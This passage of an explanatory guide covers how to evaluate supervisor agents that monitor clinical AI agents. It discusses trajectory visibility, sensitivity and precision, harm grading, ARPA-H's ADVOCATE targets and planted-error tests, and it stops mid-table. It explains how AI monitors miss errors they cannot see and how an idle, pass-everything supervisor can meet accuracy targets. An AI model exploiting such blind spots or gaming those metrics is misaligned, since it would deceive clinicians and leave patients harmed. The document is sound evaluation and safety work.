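# How to Evaluate a Supervisor Agent for Medical AI

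## What a supervisor agent does and how its decisions can be right or wrong

A supervisor agent is an AI system that checks what another AI system proposes to say or do and decides whether it goes ahead. In medicine, it supervises a clinical agent, which is software, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that advises patients or clinicians or acts in the health record, for instance by ordering tests or drafting prescriptions. The supervisor can allow a proposed action, attach a warning to it, block it, or escalate it to a clinician. Evaluating a supervisor means measuring how often those decisions are right and whether they make patients safer. ARPA-H, a US federal agency that funds health research, is now paying for heart failure agents and for a separate supervisory agent, which Stanford University will build to monitor them.

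### One review, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. Spironolactone is a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist, a class of drugs that helps in heart failure but can raise blood potassium, sometimes enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The man reports he still gets breathless on the stairs, and his clinical agent drafts an order to double the dose to 50 mg. The last potassium result in his record is seven months old.

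That old result is the problem. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a dosing module should not recommend more of this drug class without recent potassium and kidney function results. It also classes any dose change as high-risk, so that a human stays in the loop. The framework is conceptual and has not been deployed, but the rule about recent results is concrete enough for a supervisor to apply.

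The supervisor can apply the rule only if it can see what the agent did. Suppose it receives only the agent's final message, which says that the dose was raised to 50 mg and follow-up is in four weeks. The message would be the same if the agent had checked a fresh potassium result, so the supervisor can't detect the omission from it. To catch the omission, the supervisor needs the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's run (the task, the tool calls, the data returned, the reasoning and the final answer). Ghafouri (2026) formalizes this point in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* If an error doesn't change what the checker sees, the checker will on average flag the faulty run no more often than the correct one, and using a better model does not help.

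Next comes the decision. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a rule-based supervisor, so far a proof of concept on retrospective hospital records, that takes each proposed action through five checks in order:

1. Does the agent have permission to do this, for this patient?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Does the action meet the prerequisites in local policy, and avoid what the policy prohibits?
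4. Is the plan complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which named person owns it?

The spironolactone order would pass the first two checks because the agent has access to the patient and the potassium value comes from his record. It would fail the third in any hospital whose policy requires a recent result. Besides approval, ClinGuard has three possible verdicts. "Revise" returns the order to the agent with an instruction, perhaps to get the blood test first. "Veto" stops the order, and "escalate" sends it to a person.

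Any decision other than a pass counts as a flag, including a warning, a request for revision, a block or an escalation, but these decisions affect the patient differently. A warning can let the order proceed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds, which may be a human, an agent with wider permissions or an external workflow. If nobody responds, as may happen overnight, an escalation has the same effect as a block.

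Someone also has to act on the supervisor's flag. The clinical agent acts on a request for revision, and the prescriber or a pharmacist would act on an escalated dose change. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that pharmacists should oversee any agent that deals with medication. Either the agent or the human can make a mistake. If a tired pharmacist dismisses the warning, the man still gets the double dose even though the supervisor made the right decision.

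### DxDirector's supervisor

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor in enough detail to follow a single decision. The clinical agent, DxDirector-7B, starts from a patient's vague complaint and works towards a diagnosis in steps, asking a physician for examinations and laboratory tests when it needs them. A second model, GPT-4o, monitors the run. At each step, GPT-4o receives the agent's questions, answers and current reasoning, along with any results physicians have entered, such as a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L.

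GPT-4o uses a set of high-risk rules in addition to general medical knowledge. The researchers compiled the rules from the policies of top-tier Chinese hospitals, and medical specialists reviewed them. They cover unstable vital signs, critical laboratory and imaging findings, time-critical conditions such as sepsis and stroke, safety and legal concerns such as suicidal plans or suspected abuse, and actions outside the agent's scope. At every step, a separate ranking model picks the ten rules that best match the current input. GPT-4o receives these ten, each written as a short testable check with its threshold, along with the patient's facts and an instruction to decide whether the situation warrants a red. It then returns green or red.

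On red, the agent stops ordering tests and interpreting results, though it may still summarise. The physician in charge receives a card with the complaint, the latest facts, and the rules and thresholds that matched, and the system does nothing more until the physician acknowledges the card. A log records the inputs, the matched rules, the times and the acknowledgments.

The supervisor has no verdict between green and red, so every flag both blocks and escalates, and a mistaken red always causes an unnecessary halt. The ranking model may leave the relevant rule out of the ten, or GPT-4o may receive the rule and misapply it, and a test that records only the colour cannot distinguish these failures. Most of the rules describe a patient in danger, not an error by the agent, so a red for suspected stroke can be correct even when the agent's next proposed step was also correct. Flagging such patients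 is sensible, but it is a different task from catching the spironolactone order, and a score on one is little evidence of performance on the other.

### How a supervisor differs from an LLM judge and a human overseer

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output, usually after the output has been delivered and without the power to block it. Researchers use LLM judges because expert review is slow and expensive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used them. Where those studies compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

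The same model can serve as a judge or a supervisor, but a model that scores well as a judge may not do well as a supervisor, because the two jobs give it different information. A judge reads a finished run and may even know that it failed, while a supervisor has to decide halfway through, when the run might still turn out fine.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much this matters in a simulated online retailer's back office rather than a hospital. In one condition, a model read a whole run that it knew had failed and named one step to replace. In the other, the model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, just before it took effect, and could replace one action per run without knowing how the run would end. The researchers then restored the simulation to the point of the replacement, let the original agent continue from there, and measured how often it succeeded.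 They subtracted the agent's success rate when restarted at the same point with its original action, so that recoveries due to chance were not credited to the replacement.

On the same 62 failing runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it diagnosed the failures afterward and by 30.6 points when it supervised live. It was among the best diagnosers but the weakest of five live supervisors. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The researchers found no reliable difference for the other three models that did both jobs. Because only one model in four showed a gap, and the tasks were refunds and stock corrections, this is weak evidence about medicine. I think most evaluators would agree that it is still enough to rule out using a judge's score in place of a test of the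 supervisor.

A human overseer is a clinician who reviews the agent's proposals and has the authority to accept or refuse them. At the third level in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), the agent drafts orders and messages and puts them in a queue, and nothing is executed until a clinician has independently reviewed it. Wu and colleagues point out that such review depends on attention, often leaves no structured rationale, and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

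A supervisor can work alongside an overseer or decide what the overseer sees. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built the second kind of system, in which layers of AI agents review a case and bring in a clinician when they request one. They tested it on safety benchmarks but did not deploy it. The agents that requested a clinician often reported high confidence, mostly in cases they had rated as high or critical risk, so an escalation doesn't necessarily mean that the supervisor is unsure. A clinician who reads every order may still catch one that the supervisor wrongly passed, but if the clinician reads only what the supervisor escalates, nobody checks the orders it passes.

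### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

To score a supervisor, evaluators need a reference label of safe or unsafe for each action, assigned independently of the supervisor. An action or omission is unsafe if its potential harm is unacceptable under criteria set before the test. Because each action is labeled safe or unsafe and the supervisor either flags or passes it, there are four possible outcomes.

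The table fills them in for an invented hospital where a clinical agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe action | Safe action | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervisor flags | 160 correct flags (true positives) | 294 false alarms (false positives) | 454 |
| Supervisor passes | 40 missed failures (false negatives) | 9,506 correct passes (true negatives) | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

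The spironolactone order belongs in the left-hand column. If the man's potassium and kidney function had been normal last week, the same order could have belonged in the right-hand column, and flagging it would have been a false alarm. A false alarm that stops or delays a safe action is an inappropriate block. Such a block would have kept him on the lower dose until someone cleared the order.

Four measures follow from the table.

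- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe actions that the supervisor flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of safe actions that it passes: 9,506 of 9,800, or 97%.
- Prevalence is the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that mark a truly unsafe action: 160 of 454, or about 35%.

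A specificity of 97% sounds comfortable, yet almost two flags in three are false alarms. The reason is that safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so a 3% error rate among them produces more flags than an 80% success rate among the unsafe ones. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 87% if one action in five were unsafe, and about 12% if one in 200 were. Although the supervisor would be identical in all three hospitals, clinicians would probably trust it where precision was 87% and learn to ignore it where precision was 12%.

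Overall accuracy is misleading here because it favors a supervisor that passes every action. Such a supervisor would score 98%, while the one in the table agrees with the reference label on 9,666 actions, or 96.7%.

DxDirector's published results show why the mix of cases matters. Xu and colleagues altered 500 cases from three diagnostic datasets to introduce red risks, such as a dangerous laboratory result, and reported a recall of 98.59% and a precision of 92.47%. The recall is impressive for dangers the researchers wrote into the cases. The precision will not carry over to a ward, because it depends on the proportion of dangerous cases in the test. If, for example, half the test cases were red, the two figures would imply a specificity of about 92%, and precision would fall to roughly 20% on a ward where 2% of cases were red.

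The researchers also tested the supervisor on ten real emergency patients, all critically ill, and it identified the risk in all ten, but a supervisor that returned red for everybody would have done the same. Wu and colleagues note a similar limitation in an earlier demonstration outside medicine, where "Sentinel Agents" intercepted all 162 staged attacks but were not tested on any harmless cases, so their false-positive rate is unknown.

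An evaluation therefore has to answer three questions.

**What gets through?** In the example it is 40 unsafe actions, hidden among 9,546 passes that nobody has a particular reason to reopen.

The supervisor wrongly stops at most 294 safe actions, and fewer if some of its flags on them were warnings that let the order proceed.

The supervisor's **added contribution** is the change in safety, delay and workload from adding it to the safeguards already in place. The table doesn't measure this, because a pharmacist or an existing alert in the health record might have caught many of the 160 anyway, and clinicians might override the supervisor on some of the rest. Measuring it requires comparing care with and without the supervisor.

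## Deciding what counts as unsafe and what result would be good enough

The invented hospital's count of 200 unsafe actions depends on how someone defined "unsafe." Evaluators should write down that definition, and the result that would count as a pass, before anyone labels a case. If they wait until they see the results, they can argue that the actions the supervisor missed weren't really dangerous, which can raise the score without any change in the supervisor.

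The written plan must specify what counts as one case, what the supervisor can see, how to grade harm, when doing nothing is an error, which differences in clinical practice are acceptable, and what the pass mark is.

### One case, and what the supervisor can see

The unit being scored can be a message, an order, a whole trajectory, or a patient episode, meaning everything the agent does for one patient over a fixed period. The same supervisor gets a different score under each. Suppose the 10,000 actions belong to 2,000 patients, with five actions each. If the supervisor wrongly flags 3% of safe actions and its false alarms are independent, it will flag something in about 14% of episodes in which nothing was wrong (1 − 0.97⁵). Its specificity is then 97% per action and about 86% per episode. Prevalence also depends on the unit. If 200 unsafe actions are spread over 200 patients, 10% of episodes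 are unsafe, but if each affected patient has four of them, 2.5% are.

Episode scores also reward luck. If the supervisor passes the spironolactone order and then flags a harmless message about salt to the same man, the episode counts as a catch. Scoring only the final answer can count a run as a success even when decisions along the way could have hurt the patient. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) replayed 300 hospital cases one checkpoint at a time, releasing only the evidence available at each checkpoint, and rated the potential harm of every test, treatment and disposition. The clinical AI systems it examined sometimes reached the correct diagnosis through decisions that could have caused harm.

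When a supervisor can stop individual actions, the single action is the sensible main unit to count. Checkpoints, the points at which the agent was due to decide something, are still useful for counting omissions, because an agent that fails to order a test proposes no action to score. The plan should also state whether the same bad order submitted three days in a row counts as one unsafe action or three. Counting the first and reporting the repeats separately keeps one mistake from dominating the results.

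A supervisor can flag an unsafe order for the wrong reason. If it objects to the spironolactone order because the man is 71, it has caught the error by accident, and the agent may resubmit the same order. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, corrections that gave clinical specifics resolved 73.6% of first errors, while just rejecting the decision resolved 24.8%. That gap is large enough to justify recording the reason for every flag, even if the reasons don't count toward the headline sensitivity.

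The plan also lists what the supervisor receives for each case, which should include the data that the health record returned, as Ghafouri recommends for LLM judges. The list needs a cut-off time. If a normal potassium result of 4.3 mmol/L arrives an hour after the agent submits its order, neither the supervisor nor the person assigning the reference label should use it, because it doesn't change how risky the order was when somebody could have stopped it. If the hospital's interface won't supply some of the data in live use, the test should withhold it too. Some misses will then come from the missing data rather than the model, but the same misses would reach patients in live use.

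### Grading potential harm

Hospitals already have a widely used scale for medication errors, the nine-category index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The table paraphrases the definitions from NCC MERP (2022) and adds an invented outcome of the spironolactone order for each category.

| Category | Definition | The spironolactone order |
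|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The order screen hides the date of the last potassium result |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A pharmacist cancels the doubled dose |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | He takes one 50 mg dose, with no effect |
| D | Reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm no harm, or intervention to prevent it | He needs extra blood tests, which are normal |
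| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | His potassium rises, he feels weak, and his doctor treats him |
| F | Temporary harm that required hospitalization or prolonged it | The hospital admits him for two nights |
| G | Permanent harm | A cardiac arrest leaves him with brain damage |
| H | Required intervention to sustain life | He needs resuscitation and recovers |
| I | Death | He dies of an arrhythmia |

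Categories E to I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the harm, so nobody has to prove that the error caused it.

The index classifies errors by their outcome (NCC MERP, 2022), which suits incident reports but not the evaluation of a supervisor. A blocked order never reaches the patient, so it falls into category B however dangerous it was. A supervisor that caught every lethal order would therefore appear to have caught nothing serious.

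Researchers who study human prescribers address this by rating the harm an error could have caused. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists rated each error as if it had reached the patient, so they used only categories C to I. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, staff intercepted 329 of 341 erroneous prescriptions. Raters judged that about 81% of the intercepted errors would have had no impact, but that 2.6% would have caused permanent injury and another 2.6% would have put the patient's life at risk.

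Evaluators still have to choose where on the scale "unsafe" begins. *Prescribing errors in children*, a study of a hospital before and after it introduced computerized ordering, treats A to D as minor and concentrates on E to I. Before the new system, 424 of 1,802 errors fell in E to I. Starting at C instead would have raised the count to 1,420, more than three times as many. In a supervisor test, moving the line from E to C in the same way would more than triple the prevalence and change every figure that depends on it. In the running example, "unsafe" begins at E, and F to I count as severe.

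It is harder to decide how likelihood should count. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of AI advice to caregivers, defines severity as the most serious clinically supported consequence, however unlikely. Applied loosely, that rule would put nearly every heart drug in category I, since almost any of them can be fatal. The study limits this by telling the grading model not to assume facts about the patient that aren't in the case. It seems better to grade severity and likelihood separately, and to require a minimum of each before an action counts as unsafe.

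### Omissions and acceptable alternatives

An evaluation plan that counts only harmful actions could miss most of the severe errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 consultation tasks between primary care and specialists, found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in recommendations from LLMs and clinical AI tools. None of those systems was a supervisor, and the proportion will differ elsewhere.

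A criterion for an omission has to specify what the agent should have done and by when. Otherwise, reviewers can't rule out that the agent was about to do it. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tested patient-facing health agents, the most common safety shortcoming was that agents recognized suicidal thoughts but did not give the number of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Anyone can check a criterion such as "does not give the 988 number in the same message", whereas reviewers would disagree about what counts as "responds inadequately to suicidal thoughts".

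Omissions also need severity grades. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of an omission from 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and four of the five other models scored 1. A yes-or-no label would have treated those five models as equally bad. It is also a mistake to penalize an agent for every sentence it might have added. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, advice from an earlier turn still counts unless the assistant withdraws or replaces it, so failing to repeat it is not an omission.

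Two clinicians can also treat the same patient differently without either being wrong. One cardiologist might raise the man's spironolactone after a blood test, and another might adjust his diuretic first. The caregiver study accepts an established alternative that meets the patient's needs, even if it differs from the reference action. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* goes further by rating clinical validity separately from harm, so a choice isn't rated unsafe just because it is second-best. A supervisor test needs the same separation, because otherwise a supervisor that flags every departure from its preferred guideline earns credit for catching mere disagreements.

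### A complete criterion for one order

Atman Health is building one of the heart failure agents that ARPA-H is funding. Its chief medical officer, Rahul Deo (2026), says that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with raised potassium, kidney injury or an arrhythmia. The following is an example of a criterion for such orders, with invented thresholds that a hospital would replace with its own policy.

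| Part | Text of the criterion |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any order that starts or increases spironolactone, a similar drug or a potassium supplement for an adult outpatient with heart failure |
| Evidence | What the health record contained when the agent submitted the order |
| Unsafe if any of these holds | No potassium and kidney function results from the past 14 days; latest potassium above 5.0 mmol/L; latest eGFR (a measure of kidney function) below 30; no repeat potassium test booked within 7 days of the change |
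| Safe if | Both results are recent and within limits, and the agent has booked the repeat test; or the pharmacy cannot release the drug until results within those limits arrive, and the agent has booked the repeat test |
| Does not make it safe | Telling the patient to watch for palpitations; a normal result that arrives after the order |
| Acceptable alternatives | Keeping the present dose while awaiting a test; another established heart failure treatment that suits the patient |
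| Potential severity | F if results are missing or old, or no repeat test is booked; H if potassium or kidney function is outside the limits |

The man's last result is seven months old, so his order is unsafe, with a potential severity of F. If he'd had a potassium of 4.4 and an eGFR of 62 last week, and the agent had booked a repeat test, the same order would be safe. The agent could also have made it safe without a recent result by having the pharmacy hold the prescription until the blood test came back.

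A result 15 days old fails this criterion by one day, but many cardiologists would not be concerned. Evaluators can label results between 15 and 30 days old as borderline and report them separately, as long as the plan specifies this in advance. Precise wording also allows software to assign some labels. Ghafouri assigned potential harm by predefined rules and listed the absence of expert review among the study's limitations. Rules work well for checking the age of a blood test but poorly for deciding whether an alternative treatment suited the patient, so clinicians still have to make that judgment.

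### What ARPA-H requires of its supervisor

The main public specification for a medical supervisor comes from ADVOCATE, the ARPA-H program behind the heart failure agents. In its January 13 solicitation, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), ARPA-H asked for a supervisory agent that works for any disease. The supervisor should assess the risk of the clinical agent's action or inaction, the urgency of the patient's condition, and the accuracy and uncertainty of the clinical agent's reasoning. It then decides whether the output can proceed or should go to a clinician, and can force the clinical agent into a safe mode. ARPA-H wants to move beyond having clinicians approve every output, so in many cases nobody would review what the supervisor passes.

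ARPA-H announced Stanford's award on September 9, 2026, and Stanford is the only team building a supervisor for the program. Its design filters outliers, screens the rest against rules, and then uses a "deep-research auditing agent" for the most demanding checks, with a written rationale for each claim. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the external evaluator.

The solicitation schedules two independent evaluations, each lasting two months. The one at month 9 uses synthetic patients. At month 21, people with health-record profiles interact with the agents, and evaluators compare the clinical agent with cardiologists. If the program started in September 2026, months 9 and 21 fall around June 2027 and June 2028. ARPA-H will use the results when deciding at months 12 and 24 which teams continue. The agency planned to choose between competing teams, but with only one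 supervisor team, the fixed targets will probably matter more than any ranking.

| Supervisor target | First phase (1A, months 1–12) | Second phase (1B, months 13–24) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ascertaining the clinical agent's accuracy | >85% | >95% |
| Recognizing high-quality treatment recommendations | >85% | >95% |
| Quantifying the hallucination rate | >85% | >95% |
| Determining the uncertainty of clinical inference | >85% | >95% |
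| Determining clinical acuity and intervention risk | >90% | >97% |
| Judging whether tasks went to the right members of the care team | >90% | >97% |
| Response latency | <3 s | <1 s |

ARPA-H also set target scores for the clinicians' app and for the quality of the summaries clinicians receive. It amended the solicitation on February 5 and February 23, 2026. BidPulsar's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* reproduces both notices, and neither lists the section with the targets as changed. Apadula reports in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that the February 23 amendment narrowed the clinical agent to heart failure and made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals. The schedule may have changed since, because ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* allows the government to refine teams'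 timelines during contract negotiations.

The published table gives no method for computing any of the percentages. "Quantifying the hallucination rate" at 95% could mean finding 95% of the fabricated statements, or estimating their frequency to within 5%. It also isn't clear which stages of Stanford's design the one-second limit covers, and a deep-research audit would be hard to finish that quickly. More seriously, the table has no separate line for missed failures or false alarms. The clinical agent does have a target for serious errors, below 5% in the first phase and below 3% in the second.

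This is a solicitation, not a test protocol. ARPA-H expects the evaluator, the health systems and its own staff to develop the metrics further, and they may well add what is missing.

### Why plain accuracy fails as a pass mark

The table below gives four ways to interpret a target such as "ascertaining accuracy". It applies each one to the supervisor from the invented hospital and to a supervisor that approves all 10,000 actions without looking at them.

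| Reading | Example supervisor | Passes everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the reference label on all actions | 96.7% | 98% |
| Agreement on a test set that is half unsafe | 88.5% | 50% |
| Share of unsafe actions flagged (sensitivity) | 80% | 0% |
| Share of safe actions passed (specificity) | 97% | 100% |

Both supervisors meet a 95% target for plain agreement. If the target is 97%, the supervisor that prevents 160 unsafe actions fails, while the one that prevents none passes. On a test set in which half the actions are unsafe, the supervisor that prevents 160 would meet the first-phase target of 85% agreement but miss the second-phase target of 95%. It would miss both targets if they referred to sensitivity, the share of unsafe actions it catches. A contract that gives only a percentage could therefore favor either supervisor, depending on the measure and the test set.

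A supervisor that passes every action looks better as the clinical agent improves. ADVOCATE's second-phase target is for the clinical agent to make serious errors in fewer than 3% of its actions. If the agent meets that target and evaluators count only those errors as unsafe, this supervisor would agree with the reference label more than 97% of the time, which is the strictest target in the table.

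Both supervisors get credit for the 9,506 safe actions that the working one passes. The working supervisor also gets credit for its 160 correct flags, and the idle one for the 294 safe actions that the working one wrongly flagged. A supervisor has higher accuracy than an idle one only when its correct flags outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision is above 50%. Accuracy gives a needless query about a blood test the same weight as a missed lethal order.

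### Separate limits, and how to choose them

A usable pass mark sets separate limits for severe misses, all misses and false alarms, and the supervisor has to meet all three. Suppose 50 of the 200 unsafe actions are severe (F to I), and the supervisor misses 5 of those and 35 of the other 150. The limits in this example are also invented.

| Measure | Limit | Example supervisor | Passes everything |
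|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe unsafe actions missed | 2% | 10% (fails) | 100% (fails) |
| All unsafe actions missed | 25% | 20% (meets) | 100% (fails) |
| Safe actions flagged | 4% | 3% (meets) | 0% (meets) |

The working supervisor fails overall, and the hospital knows why. The hospital can have the developer work on the severe cases again, or require a pharmacist to read the types of orders where those cases occurred.

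The plan has to state the denominator for each limit. A vendor could truthfully report that 99.6% of the actions this supervisor passed were safe, since only 40 of its 9,546 passes were misses. That figure makes the supervisor look more effective than it is, because 98% of the actions were safe before it checked them. The plan should also require the result to meet the limit after allowing for sampling error, because 50 severe cases are too few to establish a miss rate below 2%.

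Where the limits belong depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the hospital's clinicians judge a missed failure to be *w* times as bad as a false alarm. If an action has a probability *p* of being unsafe, passing it carries an expected cost of *p* × *w*, and flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*)

At *w* = 49 the threshold is 2%, which is the prevalence in the example. On this reasoning, a hospital that has no supervisor and sets the weight above 49 should have a clinician read every order. Once the example supervisor has passed an order, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.4%, so the weight would have to exceed roughly 238 to justify reading the passed orders too. These figures assume that clinicians catch every unsafe order they read and that the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first, but neither assumption holds when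 clinicians are tired.

The same reasoning helps in choosing how sensitive to make the supervisor. A more sensitive version might catch 180 unsafe actions and raise 1,000 false alarms. It would prevent 20 more misses but raise 706 more false alarms, about 35 for each miss prevented. Most hospitals would accept that if the extra catches were orders that could stop somebody's heart. They probably wouldn't for category E errors, which a clinic visit can fix. This is a reason to set different thresholds, with matching limits, for different kinds of order.

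The harm from false alarms varies just as widely. Holding the spironolactone increase until morning leaves the man breathless for another night, but holding an urgent treatment for dangerously high potassium could kill him. Such an inappropriate block may be worse than many of the errors the supervisor is meant to catch. The plan should therefore set a separate and much stricter limit on blocks of urgent actions, and it should treat a warning that lets the order proceed as less harmful than a halt.

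## Collecting test cases from real use, simulation and planted errors

Severe errors are too rare for evaluators to test a supervisor on real cases alone. In the invented hospital, 50 of every 10,000 proposed actions are both unsafe and severe. If the clinical agent proposes 200 actions a day, an average of one will be a severe case, and clinicians would have to read all 200 to find it. Evaluators therefore add cases from simulated patients and plant errors in correct runs.

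| Source of cases | Can estimate | Cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive real cases | Prevalence, false alarms and precision at that hospital | The miss rate for rare severe errors, unless the set is very large |
| Simulated patients | How the supervisor handles errors the agent makes by itself, including in emergencies | Prevalence or precision in practice |
| Planted errors | Whether the supervisor reacts to a known error, type by type | Prevalence, precision in practice, or sensitivity to natural errors |

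### Consecutive real cases

A consecutive set contains every action the agent proposed between two dates. A hospital can collect one in shadow mode, running the supervisor on live cases and recording its decisions without acting on them. Because nobody has picked the cases, the hospital can use them to estimate the prevalence of unsafe actions and the precision clinicians would see, which is the share of flags that are correct.

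*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for mistakes by human radiologists, so it isn't a supervisor of medical AI. The researchers ran three versions on 1,000 real reports from a public archive of hospital records, without adding any errors. The simplest version flagged 192 reports, and reviewers found a real error in 12 of them, a precision of 6.3%. The best version, which rechecked each candidate error with a separate prompt, flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly, a precision of 15.9%.

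The reviewers read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the tool missed is unknown. The abstract calls the reports consecutive, but the methods describe a random sample of 250 reports from each of four types of imaging. The tool's precision could be different at a hospital that mostly takes X-rays.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patients, points out another weakness of real records. They contain only what staff charted, so evaluators can't always tell a model's failure from an incomplete record. Judging the spironolactone order by what the record contained at the time avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help if the record lists a potassium supplement that the man stopped taking in March.

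### Simulated patients

In a simulation, the designers decide what is true. *Synthetic Hospital* has 1,268 synthetic patients with constructed facts that an evaluator can verify. *ClinEnv* (2026) starts from real admissions and divides the information in each one among simulated informants. A patient agent describes symptoms in lay language, a nurse agent has the vital signs and medication record, a lab agent returns test results, and a history agent has the earlier discharge summaries. If a clinical agent raises the spironolactone dose without asking the lab agent for a potassium result, it has made the error unprompted during the run, and a supervisor can review the order as it would on a ward.

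Evaluators can repeat a simulated run as often as they like and include emergencies that nobody could ethically stage. But the number of errors the agent makes depends on which patients the designers chose. If a third of the simulated patients have kidney failure, the agent will probably propose many more dangerous potassium orders than it would in an ordinary clinic, and this will make the supervisor's precision look better. The first independent evaluation in ARPA-H's program uses synthetic patients, so it will have this limitation.

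Simulations built from real admissions also have no result to return when the agent orders a test that the real team never ordered. Some simulators don't respond to treatment at all. The health-record server in MedAgentBench, a set of simulated clinical tasks, acknowledges each order without saving it, so a wrong dose early in a run has no consequences later.

### Enriching the set with unsafe cases

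Enrichment means giving a test set a larger share of unsafe cases than the agent produces in practice. If evaluators combine 200 unsafe actions with 200 safe ones drawn at random, the example supervisor (80% sensitivity, 97% specificity) flags 160 of the unsafe actions and 6 of the safe ones. Its precision is 96% on this set (160 of 166) but 35% in the hospital.

Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from an enriched set, but raw precision, such as DxDirector's published figure, can't. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each safe test case by the number of real cases it represents. The hospital has 9,800 safe actions and the test set has 200, so each safe test case represents 49 real ones. The 6 false alarms then count as 294. Adding the 160 correct flags makes 454 flags in total, so precision is again 35%.

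That correction only works if the 200 safe actions are a fair sample. If evaluators leave out the awkward ones, such as an action that relies on a 13-day-old blood result, they will underestimate false alarms. The correction also multiplies chance variation by 49. With three fewer false alarms in the sample, the estimated precision would have been 52%, and with three more it would have been 27%.

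This uncertainty can be large even when a judge raises no false alarms in testing. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested LLM judges on a simulated customer-support desk, and the best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. So an enriched set still needs many safe cases, even though evaluators often enrich a set because they lack the time to label them.

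The source of the unsafe cases also matters. Incident reports contain errors that somebody noticed, which may be easier for a supervisor to notice. Collecting unsafe cases from the supervisor's own past flags would be worse, because a test on those would show a sensitivity near 100% no matter how many unsafe cases it had missed.

### Planted errors and the paired measure

To plant an error, evaluators copy a correct trajectory and change one thing in it. They then know what is wrong and where, but they still have to check that the change made the action unsafe.

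In the safe version of the spironolactone order, last week's results are normal and a repeat test is booked. If an evaluator deletes the step in which the agent looked up the results, the agent appears careless, but the order is still safe because the example criterion is based on what the record contained. Changing the dates so that both results are seven months old makes the order unsafe. An evaluator who didn't check whether each edit made the order unsafe would count some correct passes as missed failures.

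Errors planted by a language model need even more checking. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, asked GPT-4 to insert errors into chest X-ray reports, and two reviewers examined 198 of them. GPT-4 inserted 95% of the left/right errors as intended, but only 63% of the negation errors, such as changing "evidence of emphysema" to "no evidence of emphysema".

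Even with valid planted errors, the share a judge catches can be misleading. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of 400 runs. It caught 99% of the planted errors, which sounds excellent, and it also flagged every one of the 100 correct runs. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty copy with its own correct original:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

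Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 pairs and flags 80 of the copies and 3 of the originals. Its paired discrimination, Δ, is 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. A supervisor that flags everything scores 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. One that flags at random scores 0 on average, because it flags copies and originals equally often. The 8-billion-parameter model scored −0.012.

### The fault-injection study of clinical judges

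Ghafouri used the same paired design to test LLM judges, not supervisors, on actions in a health record. The study uses the 300 physician-written tasks in MedAgentBench, whose server holds the records of 100 de-identified patients. Only three of those tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more tasks on replacing potassium and magnesium.

Two AI agents each attempted all 315 tasks twice, for 1,260 runs. A run could serve as a correct original only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which looked at patient identity, required laboratory checks, doses and reported values. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri used a scripted one based on the benchmark's reference solution. This gave 193 correct originals, 137 from agents and 56 scripted. Software then made 416 faulty copies, each containing one error from the eight types below.

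| Planted error | The change | Copies | Flagged with the full trajectory, average of six judges |
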